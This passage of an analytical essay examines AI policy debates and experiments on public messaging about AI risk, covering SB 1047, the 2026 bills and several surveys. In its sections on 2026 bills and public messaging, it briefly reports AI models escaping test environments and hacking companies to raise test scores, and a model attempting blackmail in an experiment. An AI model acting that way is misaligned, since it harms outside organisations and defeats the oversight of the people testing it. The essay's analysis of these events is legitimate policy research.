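A sceptic could argue that the leading companies want a slowdown that would keep their rivals behind them. But a slowdown would also hurt companies that have raised enormous sums on the promise of rapid progress. The letter doesn't settle the question, because people could sign it at little risk to themselves. It asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible but commits nobody to using them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints OpenAI's endorsement, which puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The 267 people who signed anonymously weren't trying to impress anyone, though they also risked little.

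Anthropic's large share of the signatures also has two possible explanations. People who worry about AI may choose to work there, or its employees may think a slowdown would benefit a company near the front. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking signatories whether they would accept limits that bound their own employer first, and by repeating the question to any who later move to a company further behind.

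### An investor's essay

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay "Why AI will save the world" holds that AI has no goals because it is not alive. He wrote it with the government in mind, explaining that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023).

The claim about goals is one step in Andreessen's political argument. He accepts one of the risks he discusses, that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world*, 2023). He rejects a ban because he considers AI only "math and code", which anyone can get hold of. Instead, he wants the authorities to enforce existing laws against crimes committed with AI, and defenders to use AI too. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he and Casado discussed why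 the free market should decide AI's future.

Andreessen's argument for a free market in AI depends on his beliefs about competition and about how badly governments regulate, as well as on the premise that AI has no will. Without those other beliefs, a government that agreed with his essay that people own and control every AI system could just as well hold the owners strictly responsible for everything their systems do.

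Andreessen questions his opponents' motives in a section of his essay headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". He borrows an economist's account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, in which Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. In his version, the bootleggers include AI executives who would make more money if regulation shut out their competitors. The same question about motive applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation might burden.

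Andreessen later gained unusual access to government. In December 2024 he said he was spending about half his time helping President-elect Donald Trump (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*). Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, advised the White House on AI until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. Andreessen also joined the president's council of science advisers. Eight of the council's 15 members in Trump's first term were university scientists, but the American Institute of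 Physics found only one among the new appointees.

None of this proves that officials adopted his theory of AI. A rich supporter with a large firm might have had the same access without writing the essay. His later arguments didn't depend on the theory either. In November 2025, Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". That argument is about the cost of complying with many different laws, and its strength doesn't depend on whether AI has goals. The next month, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered cumbersome. Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a critical profile by an advocacy group, cites Bloomberg's reporting that Andreessen's firm helped influence what went into the order.

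Trump ended his predecessor's requirements for safety testing within days of taking office, but his administration changed course in 2026 for a reason consistent with Andreessen's theory. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the new interest in testing to a Claude Mythos model from Anthropic that was so good at developing cyberattacks that the government saw it as a national security threat. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. An official could oppose the expansion for fear of what hackers might do with the model, without believing that the model wanted anything.

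Separating Andreessen's theory from his financial interest would require a policy on which they conflict. Heavy penalties for companies whose products help criminals might be one, since his theory blames people and his investments give him a reason to object. His preference for existing law is consistent with both, so his answer about a serious harm that no existing law covers would be more revealing.

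### Start-ups and open-source developers

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered more than one theory of danger. It applied to models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued over certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from a weapon someone built with a model's help, or mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

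Much of the opposition came from people who build on other companies' models. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter from founders who argued that the people who misuse a tool should be held responsible, not its makers. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who also invests in AI companies, argued that the bill should have regulated applications rather than the technology itself. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Developers of open models objected that once anyone can download a model's weights, its maker can't shut down the copies or control what people do with them.

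Ng's comparison fits misuse well. It fits a system acting with little supervision less well, because an electric motor doesn't look for another route when something blocks it. The complaint about open models is a different argument, and someone can make it while also believing that models can be dangerous on their own. If anything, the inability to recall a dangerous model is a stronger reason for caution before release.

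The bill's history offers some evidence about its opponents' motives. Wiener amended it during the summer so that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control. Someone who adapted another company's model would take on a developer's duties only after spending at least $10 million. Hardly any start-up would have had duties of its own under these terms. If start-ups had opposed the bill only because of their own legal burdens, most of the opposition should have faded. But Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz dismissed the changes as window dressing.

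The opponents may really have believed in regulating uses. But start-ups depend on free models from large companies such as Meta, which might have stopped releasing them if the bill passed, so the start-ups still had an interest in defeating it. Companies with similar interests disagreed about the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, Anthropic judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it even though it would probably cover his own AI company. Self-interest alone doesn't predict these positions, unless each company was calculating how the bill would hurt its rivals.

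Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected, in terms close to Ng's, that it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

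The dispute over open models continued in July 2026, when a letter defended open weights as part of the tradition of open-source software (Willison 2026). Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States and that people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but Anthropic denied ever calling for a ban on open weights. These warnings concern what people might do, although Anthropic is better known for worrying about what its models might do. They also suit Anthropic's business of selling access to closed models, so its motives are as unclear as those of the start-ups.

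### A committee that could not agree

Paul, one of the AI professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed, had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He said the members "walked away" without a standard, which was rare there. By his account, the others were unwilling to propose any standard and frustrated that they "couldn't make it somehow be a moral agent". Paul thought an AI system that merely follows orders can't be "an agent of evil", but he still believed the committee could have found some basic rules that everyone accepted.

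Paul's version of the no-volition view gave him a reason to write rules for people. By his account, other members of his committee blocked those rules by trying to settle the nature of AI first. A committee doesn't need to do that. Aviation authorities can require an airline to maintain its autopilots without deciding whether an autopilot is a moral agent. Paul's committee fits well with a model of organisational disputes that Anthis and colleagues describe, in which members promote rival frames and put off the decision if none of them wins.

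Some members may also have prolonged the argument about moral agency because they didn't want their own governments or employers to face new rules, without admitting that this was the reason. The only evidence is one frustrated man's memory, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. Minutes of the meetings would help, especially if they recorded how members responded to a rule only for people who operate AI systems.

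### What officials themselves believe

Officials have theories about AI before anyone lobbies them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Of these officials, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. These are mostly harms that people do with AI or that follow from its ordinary use. The officials were less sure about war, with 24% answering "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers.

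Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials of both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do but disagreed mainly about policy, which suggests that politicians' general views of government matter a good deal even when they agree about the dangers. Those views don't explain why Republican support rose so much in a year. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious possible explanation, but Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

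Fifty-two percent of these officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% said they did. A lobbyist or a group of engineers with a simple theory might have considerable influence on officials who feel uninformed, though most of the officials didn't expect to make such decisions within the next few years.

National security professionals know more about the subject and worry about a wider range of dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, of whom 87% had worked for the US government. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse of AI by hostile actors among the top three threats, well ahead of any other threat. The gradual handover of decisions from humans to AI tied for third, at 39%.

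But when the institute asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Most respondents evidently did not equate this with disaster, because only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. The survey closed on 15 July, a few days before OpenAI and Anthropic began to disclose their models' break-ins, so respondents were not reacting to those reports.

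People whose job is to think about enemies might be expected to name enemies as the main threat, whatever they believed about AI. Their answers about nuclear weapons count against this explanation, since there the outcome they feared most was an accident. They also supported limits on machines as well as on adversaries:

| Proposed limit | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
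| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

More people would ban autonomous military action than would ban autonomous killing, which is odd because the first includes the second. Perhaps some took "military action" to mean starting a conflict and thought "lethal autonomy" included defensive systems that already exist.

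The Pentagon's official position is less cautious than these answers. Its AI strategy of January 2026, which the institute quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon thus accepts that alignment might fail but considers falling behind a rival worse, which is different from the no-volition view. Evidence that AI systems pursue goals would not by itself refute this position, though evidence about how badly they might fail could.

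### Theories of danger in the bills of 2026

By late summer, some lawmakers were describing AI as something that acts for itself. A week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), saying that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped and hacked real organisations "on their own". In September, the sponsors of three state laws wrote of agents "scheming" and "going rogue" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Later that month, members of both parties called such incidents "warning shots" in a letter covered by FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

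Some of these descriptions are more accurate than others. OpenAI's agents did escape a locked test environment, according to Axios, and broke into at least two companies to score higher on a test. Anthropic's models didn't have to escape, because a contractor had left the internet connection open. If lawmakers overlook the people who set the tasks and made the mistakes, they could write rules that cover models but not the companies that test them.

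Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three federal AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. People could support these measures whether they fear misuse or loss of control. The bills' other provisions differ more.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lot would depend on which dangers the regulator chose to evaluate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement makes most sense if the danger begins when outsiders get access, as it does with misuse. It would not by itself have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests.

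The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reflecting a theory of lost control. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice trouble during development, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, similar to the limits that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to make possible. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court could apply that rule without deciding whether a model has goals, just as it can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite without determining the dog's intent. Someone who believes that AI has no will and that people are always responsible should find this provision easy to accept. If start-ups and investors who hold that view oppose it, that will be some evidence that self-interest, or distrust of regulators, matters more to them than the theory.

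Separate bills addressed fears about weapons. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House introduced three proposals that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would write Anthropic's restrictions into federal law. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule that bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include Gillibrand's proposal to also bar AI from nuclear targeting.

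As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills on frontier AI had become law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

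## What experiments show about messages to the public

Campaigners and academics have been testing what to tell voters about AI. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Understanding an argument, finding it compelling, changing a probability estimate and supporting a policy are separate outcomes, and a message that achieves one may not achieve the others. For example, a woman might understand an argument that AI could end humanity and find it compelling, but leave her estimate of the probability at 2% because she trusts engineers to fix the problem. She may still sign a petition for safety tests because she worries about scams.

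### Arguments, counterarguments and music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered", then read one of eleven arguments. They said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One argument was a control. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

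AI Impacts showed some participants counterarguments below the argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it reports for this version, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

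The average rise in the main poll was "about 1.3%". AI Impacts does not specify the unit, but an average of changes in probability would be in percentage points. Estimates averaged 24%, so a typical argument would have raised that average to a little over 25%, or only to 24.3% if the rise was relative. Even this small effect may be partly luck, since chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 20% and 15% in about one in 15 polls of this size.

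In public debate somebody usually replies to a warning, so the version with counterarguments may be closer to real life. But it was tested on only 40 people, in a different poll from the 500, so something other than the counterarguments could explain why they moved the other way.

People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of extinction risk. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have rated it highly as an argument that AI will contribute to music, without thinking it had anything to do with extinction. Other answers are harder to explain, such as that of a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

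The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, including people using AI as a catastrophic tool. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised them less. We would expect this if many people hold something like the no-volition view. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* bases its argument about "competent non-aligned agents" on the premise that people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously. Someone who rejects that premise has no reason to consider the rest of the argument, but could still be persuaded by an argument about misuse, which doesn't depend on it. However, only about 45 people in the main poll read each argument, and about a third of them changed their estimate, so the ranking depends on roughly 16 people per argument.

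The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction. Half the participants estimated the probability at 11% or more, so the figure may have reassured them. A warning that cited an expert with a much higher estimate might have had a different effect.

### Alarming and hopeful articles

Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports a much larger effect. The Observatory, which campaigns to make such risks better known, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch residents in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

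A video may well persuade people better than a paragraph of argument, but the Observatory had no control group. It asked people the same question before and after they watched an alarming video, so they could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Some of the 6.8-point change could come from people giving that answer to be polite.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who shared the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. For the dissertation, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

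The fearful article raised people's rating of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

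Support for policy followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for this. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, although an automatic summary on the forum presents the result as a finding that hope wins more support for regulation. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

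Johanna suggests that the hopeful article raised support for regulation because its readers thought regulation would work. This is plausible, and in Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who believed that governments have the power to regulate AI were also more likely to support a slowdown. But Johanna randomized only which article people read, not what they felt or believed afterwards, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to say that it works. There was also only one article of each kind, so a well-written paragraph in one of them, rather than hope, could explain the difference.

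Johanna asks readers to interpret the study with caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Every article in it described both misuse and loss of control, so the results can't show which danger persuaded anyone. Lightspeed Grants funded the study, and the write-up includes advice for people who communicate AI risk.

### Policy support without fear of catastrophe

People can also support safety measures without accepting the argument for them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which American men and women reacted to scripts about AI as they listened. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls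 on chips.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified.

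This fits the AI Impacts polls, where expert opinion did poorly. People can also judge an incident for themselves, while believing a chief executive's warning means trusting someone who sells the product. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including adding a passage about how much the danger sounds like Hollywood. The report doesn't include the number of participants or any measure of the effect, and its aim was to find a winning case for safety rules. It is useful as a source of ideas for experiments, but it is weak evidence for the size of any effect.

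The groups still differed over who should act. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which message would be most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages.

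Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second, with all three messages about children doing about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked third and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups, so the abstract's claim that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is slightly overstated.

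Forced-choice experiments can rank messages but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose a warning about extinction would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a warning about jobs would persuade 35. Most people might still pick the jobs warning when shown both. The ranking could be the same if the figures were 1 and 2, or if nobody would sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people found compelling and inferred from this what would mobilise them. They did not give participants a petition to sign or compare them with people who had seen no message.

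Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that inference. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank highest and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

The researchers say existential risk is a weak message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. Johanna's results count against a strong version of the claim about death, because the frightening article made people more worried and slightly more willing to read about the risks and discuss them.

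Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want public pressure over everyday harms to produce laws, such as compulsory testing, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, so they were at least willing to report that the message that had convinced them did badly with others. Their survey predates the break-ins of 2026. They argue that extinction did badly because it seemed remote from anything people had seen. If so, a widely reported incident could change the ranking.

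### Describing AI as an agent

Critics of phrases like "the model thinks" and "the AI decided" worry that they make people believe machines have minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested part of this worry on 815 Americans with no background in computing (*How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, 2026). Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. Half the versions used human-like language and half avoided it. For example, a human-like version described how nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them".

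Before and after reading the articles, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers also tested whether participants had understood the articles, and kept only the people who got at least seven of nine questions right. AI Impacts only asked people whether they understood.

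The human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. On loss of control, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the kind the researchers considered meaningful.

The other 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet. It combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. On five-point scales, these readers' view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues found the change in their fear of losing control inconclusive, but the other groups' answers suggest that the packet did raise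 it:

| Packet | Readers | Loss of control, before | Loss of control, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Doomsday | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Every group's score fell, most likely because the questions changed. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. A before-and-after comparison therefore hides any increase in fear. Comparing the groups' final scores is fairer, because people were assigned to groups at random and the groups started with similar scores. People who had read about doomsday ended about 0.6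 points above those who had read about recommendation systems and 0.2 above those who had read about language models. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the larger gap is well beyond what chance would explain, and the smaller one is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the table, people who read about language models also ended up more worried about control than people who read about recommendation systems, whatever the wording. One likely reason is that both versions of the language-model packet included the statement that nobody fully understands these systems, and one of the final questions was about AI acting in ways that nobody fully understands. People seem to have responded to the articles' content rather than the choice of verbs.

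Hou and colleagues did not ask people whether AI has goals, so their results don't settle whether describing AI as an agent makes people believe that it is one. Their closest question asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. On average, every group ranked the AI system last both before and after reading, regardless of the wording. The researchers also counted human-like phrases in people's descriptions of a chatbot conversation. They report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday packet increased these phrases, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 falls in the range they define as inconclusive.

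Chen and colleagues did ask about minds, and their video presenting language models as companions raised ratings of the models' emotional capacities, including intentions, by about half a point out of seven. An explicit claim that AI can be a companion may therefore change beliefs about AI minds even though scattered verbs do not. Frightening pictures seem to have as little effect as verbs. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment with a nationally representative sample, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, while images of menacing film robots had no effect on opinion.

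### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction, even effective ones, because they fear the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

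| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | not asked | -0.42 | +0.11 |

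The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one step on the scale while the rest stay put. The headlines made AI seem modestly more capable of catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of immediate harm as well.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

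In June, people in all the groups thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. Extinction also ranked low in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. But the headlines still raised concern about existential harm, so a theme can rank last and still change opinions.

Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, so she is an unlikely advocate for warnings about it. That makes her result more persuasive, although it applies only to what individuals think. A person can give two dangers high ratings without having to choose between them, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. Freire and colleagues note that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts institutions, which was the concern of many of the critics.

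### Effects measured in one sitting

None of these researchers report contacting participants again days or weeks later, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Johanna asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months, but did not check whether they had. The Existential Risk Observatory did not study how long the effects lasted either, and relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, and Field's reading experiment with AI professionals also have no reported follow-up.

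Small effects could also add up. Hou and colleagues point out that people repeatedly encounter descriptions of AI as human-like, so an experiment with a single reading could miss a slow change in their beliefs.

Trippenbach and colleagues used internet searches as a rough guide to what holds the public's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on those searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The researchers call these data illustrative, and people can stay worried about something long after they stop searching for it.

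## What changes the minds of technically trained people

The few attempts to measure how much arguments about AI change machine-learning researchers' minds have mostly found small changes or none. But several were too small to detect a modest change, and most had no control group. We might still expect a good argument to persuade researchers more easily than the public, because they can check its claims against what they already know.

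### Five minutes of reading

In an experiment within Field's survey of AI professionals, respondents rated nine statements about AI, spent a few minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment. Another came from an essay by Bill Joy that warns mainly about technologies other than AI, and a third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The control text, a magazine article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

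Eighty-seven of the 111 respondents reached the last part of the survey. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario drew much the same response as the magazine article. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion, with only about 22 readers per text. Given how widely the answers varied, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts would have required a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after reading could reduce that to about 0.6 points if most people answered similarly both times. But when Hoes and Gilardi showed the public headlines about existential risk, ratings on a five-point scale moved by less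 than 0.3. Field's experiment would have detected an effect of that size only about one time in four, even with the before-and-after comparison.

Some readers thought the texts were badly argued. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, because the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Neither reader seems ignorant of AI, and a text with better evidence might have persuaded them.

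### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

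*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, and the median rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had previously heard a little about the argument, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of those who called their familiarity "expert level", 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

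| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only move by whole ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

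The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their reactions are a poor guide to those of engineers who would never have gone.

The event had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People answered the same question twice in one evening, after learning which answer the speaker favoured. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The organisers could have created a control group by holding the event twice, assigning people to an evening at random, and surveying everybody after the first one.

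Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. But only two experts changed their estimates, which could easily be chance, and the other eight may already have known the arguments. The newcomers heard a skilled advocate, and a skilled sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way.

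"Expert" here means someone familiar with the argument about extinction. The survey did not ask whether respondents had trained a model or written software, so an engineer who had never read about AI risk would count as a newcomer.

### What researchers said to Gates

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Field used these interviews to write the survey's statements. Gates chose nearly all the researchers from those who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Fifty-five people accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second.

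Those who rejected the arguments often said that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch it before release. Others said that nobody would give a system an objective that rewarded such behaviour, or that humans don't share one another's goals perfectly either. Seventeen people said misuse was the bigger problem.

The objection about objectives has the same weakness as the idea that a program does what its makers built it to do. Testing is a better answer if the tests resemble real use. The tests also need to be safe, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

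Gates contacted most of the researchers again five or six months later, which few people who study persuasion about AI have done. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. A lasting effect did not necessarily mean agreement, since about 60% of those who had not accepted the first argument reported one, compared with 45% of those who had. None of the 13 people who had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment reported doing anything new.

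These figures have no comparison group either, and some people may have said out of politeness that the interview affected them. But in an hour of conversation a researcher can raise her own objection and hear a reply, which she can't do with a short text. A useful study would randomly assign researchers to a conversation or a reading and compare the effects.

### What researchers like to read

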